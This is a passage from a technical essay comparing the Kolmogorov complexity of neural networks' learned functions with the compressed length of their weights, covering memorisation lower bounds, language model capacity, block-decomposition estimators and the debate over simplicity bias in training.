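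The safety judge with an 80-bit update, described earlier, is the most extreme case of this approach. Lamb and colleagues also adapted judges with LoRA, a common and much less restricted method that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. These updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. Even for their largest dataset, with 300,567 examples, the simple formula becomes vacuous at about 870,000 bits, and all the LoRA guarantees were vacuous. The smallest updates had guaranteed error bounds of 17–23%, depending on the model, but their measured error was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

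For these judges, the length of the update mattered more than the size of the base model A. We should expect this if the guarantee depends on K(f | A), because the size of A does not count toward K(f | A).

### A lower bound from random labels

The numbers so far are all upper bounds. For a lower bound, we need a function that provably contains a lot of information. Training a network until it reproduces random labels for the images in a training set gives us one. We can recover the labels from the images and any program for the network's function, so the program can't be much shorter than the labels.

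Lotfi and colleagues make this precise, including the case where the network hasn't learned the labels perfectly. Let N be the number of bits in the random labels, and let M be the number of bits needed to encode them using the network's predicted probabilities. A program for f plus M further bits describes the labels. Hardly any random string has a description much shorter than itself, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

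K(f) ≥ N − M − log₂(1/δ) − 2,

given the images and the architecture.

If we draw the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 at random from ten classes, they have N = 166,096 bits. If a network gives every one of these random labels a probability of almost 1, M is close to 0, so with 99% probability its function's complexity is at least 166,087 bits. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9, M is about 7,600 bits and the lower bound is about 158,500 bits. The subspace code for the true labels is 9,800 bits long, although the network it describes makes many mistakes.

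Lotfi and colleagues trained networks with 500,000 parameters on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels. Whenever a network fitted the labels, its code was longer than the labels. The compression method was not at fault, because no other code could have been much shorter.

The Columbia and Princeton team proved a related result for classifiers that overfit, which do better on their training examples than on new ones. When such a classifier gets an example right, that is some evidence that the example was in its training set. The classifier therefore contains information about which examples it was trained on, so its code length, averaged over many random training sets, must be at least proportional to the number of training examples.

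The team also tested this by pruning 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various shares of the labels randomised, up to all of them. Every network learned the training set perfectly. Even when all the labels were random, the team could remove half of the weights with almost no loss of accuracy. When they removed more, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster.

A network can memorise random labels and still have a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on its function's complexity. With 500,000 parameters in a 16-bit format, the upper bound is 8 million bits and the lower bound is 166,000, a ratio of nearly 50. To narrow the gap, we have to make the network memorise as much random data as it can.

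### Filling a language model with random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much GPT-type transformers memorise. They trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. Uniformly random data contains no patterns, so a model can only improve its predictions by memorising it. The amount memorised rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

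By the inequality above, the function of a model that has memorised this much has a complexity of at least about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 5.4 billion bits for 1.5 billion parameters. The weights take 24 billion bits in a 16-bit format and 48 billion in a 32-bit one, so they are at most about 4.4 and 8.9 times as long, respectively, as the shortest program for the function.

Lossless compression narrows the gap between the bounds a little further. Tan and colleagues' entropy coder stores the bfloat16 weights of language models in about 11 to 12 bits each. If the weights of a model filled with random data compress equally well, the code is about three times as long as the lower bound and the slack is at most 7.4 to 8.4 bits per parameter. But Tan and colleagues measured models trained on text, and weights trained on random data could have a different entropy.

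The lower bound also limits lossy compression. Language models are often compressed by rounding their weights to 4 bits, which for a full model is at most 0.4 bits per parameter above the lower bound. Any code shorter than 3.6 bits per parameter must lose some of the memorised data.

The figure of 3.6 bits applies to models that have memorised as much as they can, not to every model trained on random data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of uniformly random strings, but went through the data only once to avoid memorisation. The code for the resulting models was short because there had been almost nothing to learn. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore compute either a simple function or a very complex one, depending on whether the training allows memorisation.

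### Why this doesn't carry over to text

The argument for random data relies on random strings having no short description, but text can be compressed to some extent. A model can predict many words from grammar, common phrases and facts that occur in thousands of documents, and a short program might do the same. If a model reproduces a page of text, we know only that K(f) is at least about as large as the complexity of that page, which may be much smaller than the page's length.

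We also can't expect a proof that a particular text model has a high K(f). The argument that K is uncomputable, repeated with a search through proofs instead of strings, shows that a fixed set of axioms can't prove K(f) to be above a certain size for any specific function. This limit doesn't affect the lower bound for random data, because that bound holds for nearly all random strings and doesn't require a proof for any particular one.

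The lower bound still applies to random strings that happen to be in the training text. Suppose a model can recite 1,000 random 128-bit keys when prompted with their positions in a list. Its function then has a complexity of at least about 128,000 bits. For a model with a billion parameters, this is about 0.0001 bits per parameter, so the lower bound would remain far below the upper bound.

The next table puts the two sides together for language models, in bits per parameter. It leaves out the interpreter and other small terms.

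| Function | K(f) is at least | K(f) is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Model filled with random data | 3.6 | 16 in bfloat16, or 11–12 if it compresses like a text model |
| Student of Qiu and colleagues, trained on text, 247 million parameters | no useful bound | 0.5 |
| Ordinary model trained on text | no useful bound | 11–12 |

The upper bound for the text student is about a seventh of the lower bound for a full model, so the student's function uses only a fraction of the information that a transformer of its size can hold. This conclusion doesn't depend on how well anyone can compress weights, because it compares an upper bound for one function with a lower bound for another.

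The student model has a similar average loss to an ordinary text model, but its code is more than 20 times shorter than the best lossless code for ordinary weights. If we only care about that loss, over 95% of the bits in the losslessly compressed file are unnecessary. However, the ordinary model's exact function may be more complex than the student's. If f means the exact outputs on every input, its true complexity could be anywhere from a small fraction of a bit to 11 or 12 bits per parameter, and none of these methods can determine where in that range it lies.

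## What can weight compressibility show about a bias towards simple functions?

Weight compressibility can prove that a particular function is simple, but it can't show by itself that training prefers simple functions. That preference is a claim about K(f), yet much of the evidence for it comes from measurements on weights. Some researchers openly substitute a measure of the weights for K(f). In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) name Kolmogorov complexity as a general measure of model complexity, set it aside as impractical, and use the length of a message that communicates the model's parameters instead.

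### What follows from a code length

If a lossless code stores a network's weights in 20,000 bits, the network's function has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 20,000 bits plus the usual small terms. People often draw two further conclusions that do not follow from this bound.

A network whose weights don't compress can still compute a simple function. For example, a dead unit's incoming weights can be random, and so hard to compress, without affecting the output.

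The other is that if network A compresses better than network B, A computes the simpler function. In a made-up counterexample, both networks have 4,000 weights in a 16-bit format and map 13 input bits to one output bit. Network A has memorised a table of 8,192 coin tosses, but it was trained with coarse rounding, so its weights compress to 5 bits each. Network B computes parity, but ordinary training left noise in the low-order digits of its weights, so they compress to only 11 bits each.

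| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 8,192 coin tosses | parity of 13 bits |
| Weight code | 20,000 bits | 44,000 bits |
| K(f), in Python | about 8,200 bits | at most 136 bits |
| Slack | about 11,800 bits | at least 43,864 bits |

By code length, A looks about twice as simple as B. By K(f), it is about 60 times as complex.

Even with a perfect compressor, the typical weights of a simple function can take as many bits as those of a complex function. The ideal code for a typical weight setting is about log₂ N_f bits longer than K(f), where N_f is the number of weight settings that compute f, and N_f can be very large for a simple function. Musat's theorem can't be used to rank trained networks by complexity either, because it relates K(f) to the smallest weight norm of any network that computes f, and a trained network's norm may be larger.

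A comparison of two functions' complexity is valid if an upper bound for one lies below a lower bound for the other. This was true in the last section for the student trained on text and the models filled with random data.

When code length falls during a training run, the upper bound on K(f) has fallen, but K(f) itself may have risen or fallen. The trend can also depend on the compression method. When the Oxford group rounded the weights of its modular-arithmetic networks without the low-rank step, the files for some networks no longer shrank as those networks generalised.

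### Estimating complexity from small programs

Three studies from 2026 measure weights with tools from algorithmic information theory. They all use the block decomposition method, which Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, apply to matrices of zeros and ones:

1. Researchers run a huge number of small Turing machines and record what each one prints before it stops.
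2. If a share D of the machines that stop print a certain block of bits, the block's estimated complexity is log₂(1/D). A block that one machine in 1,024 prints gets 10 bits.
3. To measure a large matrix, we cut it into blocks of 4 by 4. For each different block, we add its estimated complexity and log₂ n, where n is the number of times it occurs.

The second step relies on the coding theorem, which implies that random programs print an object more often if it has a short program. The tables cover only strings of up to 13 bits and 4-by-4 blocks, because the number of machines grows quickly with the number of states. There are already about 27 trillion machines with five states and two symbols.

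The result leaves out where each block goes, so it is not a code length. Suppose a 64 by 64 matrix consists of 256 blocks, with 128 copies each of two patterns in random order, and the tables give these patterns 22 and 31 bits. The estimate is 22 + 7 + 31 + 7 = 67 bits. But specifying the order takes about 252 bits, so almost every such matrix has a complexity far above 67 bits. The one-way bound needs a decodable code, so we can't apply it to these estimates.

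The method can also overestimate complexity. It recognises exact repeats but treats all other blocks as unrelated, even if one is the mirror image of another. A later paper by the same group, *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026), proposes describing some blocks in terms of others. Finding the best way to do this is NP-hard, and the paper outlines an implementation but reports no tests on networks.

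### Networks with binary weights

Sakabe and colleagues trained small layered networks whose weights take only two values, so the method needs no rounding. They tried 50 combinations of dataset and layer sizes, with 200 runs of each. During training they calculated the block estimate and, for comparison, the entropy of the 4 by 4 blocks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each measure's correlation with the training loss across epochs, where 1 is a perfect match.

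| Training data | Entropy | Block estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.74–0.79 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03–0.17 | 0.30–0.46 |
| Smartphone motion data | 0.68–0.77 | 0.63–0.74 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels | 0.60–0.66 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Random images and labels | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.79 |

On MNIST, the estimated complexity of the weights fell almost in step with the loss. Its advantage over entropy shrank as the networks grew, from 0.31 with 1,808 weights to 0.06 with 21,632, because the blocks are small. Only 65,536 different 4 by 4 blocks exist, so a random matrix with 16 million entries almost certainly contains all of them. Doubling such a matrix adds 16 million random bits but raises the block estimate by only about 67,000 bits, roughly one bit for each different block.

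Sakabe and colleagues conclude that training small binary networks is a form of algorithmic compression. They note that the block estimate lost its advantage when there was nothing to learn. They also say that their results do not formally prove compression or directly measure description length.

The results on shuffled labels show why we can't apply the conclusion to the function. As a network's loss on random labels falls, it must be storing information about those labels, so the lower bound on K(f) from the last section rises. But the block estimate for the weights fell along with the loss. The rise in the bound was limited, because the networks had only 3,872 binary weights and could memorise only a small part of the roughly 83,000 bits in the labels.

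The same experiment gives a valid upper bound without any estimator. A plain list of the weights takes 3,872 bits, and the code also needs a few numbers per unit for batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values. This bound is the same before and after training.

### Weights split into bit-planes

Ordinary networks don't have binary weights, and keeping only the sign of each weight produces a different network. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, instead round each weight to one of 256 evenly spaced levels, so it can be written in 8 bits. The first bits of all the weights form one binary matrix, the second bits another, and so on. They apply the block method to each of these eight matrices, add the results, and divide the sum by the value for a random object of the same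 size.

They applied this to layered networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights trained on Fashion-MNIST. With more training data, test accuracy rose and the estimate fell. In the largest network, the estimate fell to about 5% of its starting value. Neither the block method on signs alone nor gzip on the raw weights showed this pattern. When a network began to overfit, the estimate rose. In a network that grokked arithmetic modulo 97, the estimate stayed high until the network generalised and then fell.

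The method also shows which bits of the weights training has shaped. In five ImageNet classifiers, only about the top five of 16 bit-planes looked different from random bits. Rounding their weights to between 4 and 6 bits reduced their accuracy only slightly, so the measurement may help engineers choose a precision.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the complexity of the full weights equals, up to a logarithmic term, the complexity of the kept bits plus that of the dropped bits given the kept ones. Keeping more bit planes therefore leaves less complexity uncounted. But if we keep 8 bits of 32, the dropped bits can still add up to 24 bits of complexity per weight. The theorem is also about true Kolmogorov complexity, which the block tables only approximate.

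The planes can also contain the same information. If the 256 levels run from −1 to 1 and every weight lies within 0.1 of zero, each weight's 8-bit number begins with 0111 or 1000. The second, third and fourth planes are then the first with every bit flipped, but the method counts all four in full. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate complexity for this reason.

The estimate can change even if the function stays the same. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one of its ReLU units has only positive incoming weights, the largest equal to 1. We multiply these weights and the unit's bias by 16 and divide its outgoing weights by 16, which leaves the function the same. The layer's weights now range from −1 to 16, so the other units' weights fall into the lowest 31 of the 256 levels. Their first three bits are always 0, so three of the eight bit planes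 become almost blank and the estimate falls. Clipping extreme weights before rounding would prevent this if we rescaled only one unit out of many.

The initial weights usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so their true complexity is low, contrary to the claim that training starts from highly complex weights. The untrained network's function has low complexity too, so training has little room to reduce either. The estimate falls because the block tables can detect the regularities that training creates, but can't detect that a generator produced the initial weights.

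### Weights built from repeated pieces

An earlier paper from the same Copenhagen group uses a real code. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, cut a network's n weights into m blocks of s weights each. During training, they force every block to equal one of k shared patterns, called motifs. The code lists the motifs and then states which motif goes where, so at q bits per weight it takes

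k · s · q + m⌈log₂ k⌉ bits

plus a constant.

Tiny-ViT, a small vision transformer, reached 86.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with blocks of two weights and one motif for every 20 blocks, compared with 86.56% for ordinary training. The code for its weights was 3.02 times shorter than a list of 32-bit weights, or about 10.6 bits per weight. The motifs take 1.6 of those bits and their arrangement takes 9.

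The arrangement could be encoded in fewer bits still, because an entropy code would give shorter codewords to the most common motifs. In a version with blocks of four weights, the most common tenth of the motifs filled 22% of the blocks after the first epoch and 35% after the last.

A decoder can rebuild the weights exactly, so the function of this Tiny-ViT has a complexity of at most 10.6 bits per weight plus the usual small terms. This doesn't show that it is simpler than the ordinary Tiny-ViT's function, because we have only a longer code for that function and no lower bound on its complexity.

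Bakhtiarifard and colleagues state that they study the weights, not the learned function. They compared the loss around the ordinary solution and two solutions made of motifs. The three solutions lay in different parts of weight space, but the loss around each followed a similar pattern. The method seems to lead training to different weights with similar behaviour and a shorter code, which is evidence about how much longer the code for ordinary weights is than it needs to be.

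### Simple functions that few weight settings compute

We can study a bias towards simple functions more directly by asking how often each function appears when we choose the weights at random. Suppose an architecture has 2ᵂ weight settings, and N_f of them compute f. If we give common functions short codewords, we get

K(f) ≤ W − log₂ N_f + K(A) + a constant.

Any function that a large share of weight settings compute is simple. Our nine-parameter network for XOR returns 0 for every input in at least 4,096 of its 262,144 weight settings, because its output is 0 whenever the two output weights and the output bias are 0, whatever the hidden layer does. Only 20 settings compute XOR exactly. Fink (2026) shows that repeatedly applying logical rules in a globally connected architecture produces an exponential bias towards simple output functions. This evidence concerns the functions themselves,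 so the slack in any one set of weights doesn't affect it.

The converse fails, because a function with low K(f) may be computed by only one weight setting. Consider a single layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs, no activation and weights of −1, 0 or 1. If we set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, the outputs are exactly the weights attached to that input. Different weight settings therefore always compute different functions, and N_f is 1 for every function the layer can compute. One of these functions copies its input, which takes a line of code. Most of the others have no program much shorter than 1.58 million bits, but uniformly random weights are just as likely to produce any one of them as the copying function.

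Training can also fail to teach a network to copy. Suppose a fully connected network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only odd ones. The last digit is always 1, so nothing in the data links the last output to the last input, and the network can't be relied on to copy even numbers. Such networks also represent the recognition of palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions) poorly, although it too has a short program.

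If the number of possible inputs is small, we can also compress the table of a network's outputs. The compressed size is an upper bound on K(f), and it is the same for every weight setting that computes f. For the two made-up networks, a suitable compressor would correctly give A the larger bound, since A's table is random and B's follows a simple rule. When the inputs are photographs or text, the table is far too long to write down.

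### Which kind of simplicity matters?

Some researchers still think the weights are where to look for a bias towards simplicity. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that deep learning works because training is a tractable search for simple programs made of reusable parts. In a comment, a reader objected that a network's weights and a short interpreter are already a program, and that all weight settings of an architecture have the same length before compression, so the search must be for simple functions. The reader added that only the function matters for new data, because a lookup table and a wave-based algorithm for modular addition make the same predictions if they compute the same function.

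The essay's author replied that "there's no notion of function simplicity that doesn't route through implementations". A function is simple if a short program computes it, but that program may be far from the network being trained, and gradient descent works only with the current weights and their immediate surroundings. The author therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function. This program can be much smaller than the weights if, for example, many units are dead.

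Two implementations of one function can respond differently to training. For example, a network that computes a · b · x returns x both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. On the same data, the second network's function therefore changes about 50 times as much.

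The explanation also depends on real tasks having simple solutions, since a preference for them wouldn't help otherwise. The author agrees that this is a fact about the world, which we can't state in terms of one architecture's weights. For example, parity's weight code grows with the number of inputs in a network that doesn't share weights but stays the same length in a looped one, so parity would be complex for one architecture and simple for the other. This is the case for a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the model.

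Kolmogorov complexity avoids most of this dependence, though another participant noted that it still depends on the programming language. The reader who raised the original objection suggested that the resulting constant may matter when there is little data.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. One is how a network will do on new inputs, and the other is where training will go next. A network's performance on new inputs depends only on its function, so a shorter weight code is useful there only because it limits how complex that function can be. But training can go differently for two networks with the same function, so measurements on the weights are directly relevant to predicting it. A bias towards simple functions concerns the first question, although any explanation of how training produces that bias has to address the second.

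A low K(f) and a short weight code aren't enough to predict that training will find a function. Pseudorandom functions, for example, have short programs, but their outputs look random to any fast test. We could write such a program into a network's weights by hand, and a learner that tried every weight setting would find it from examples. Gradient descent can't find it in any reasonable time, because doing so would distinguish the function's outputs from random ones and break the cryptography that relies on it.
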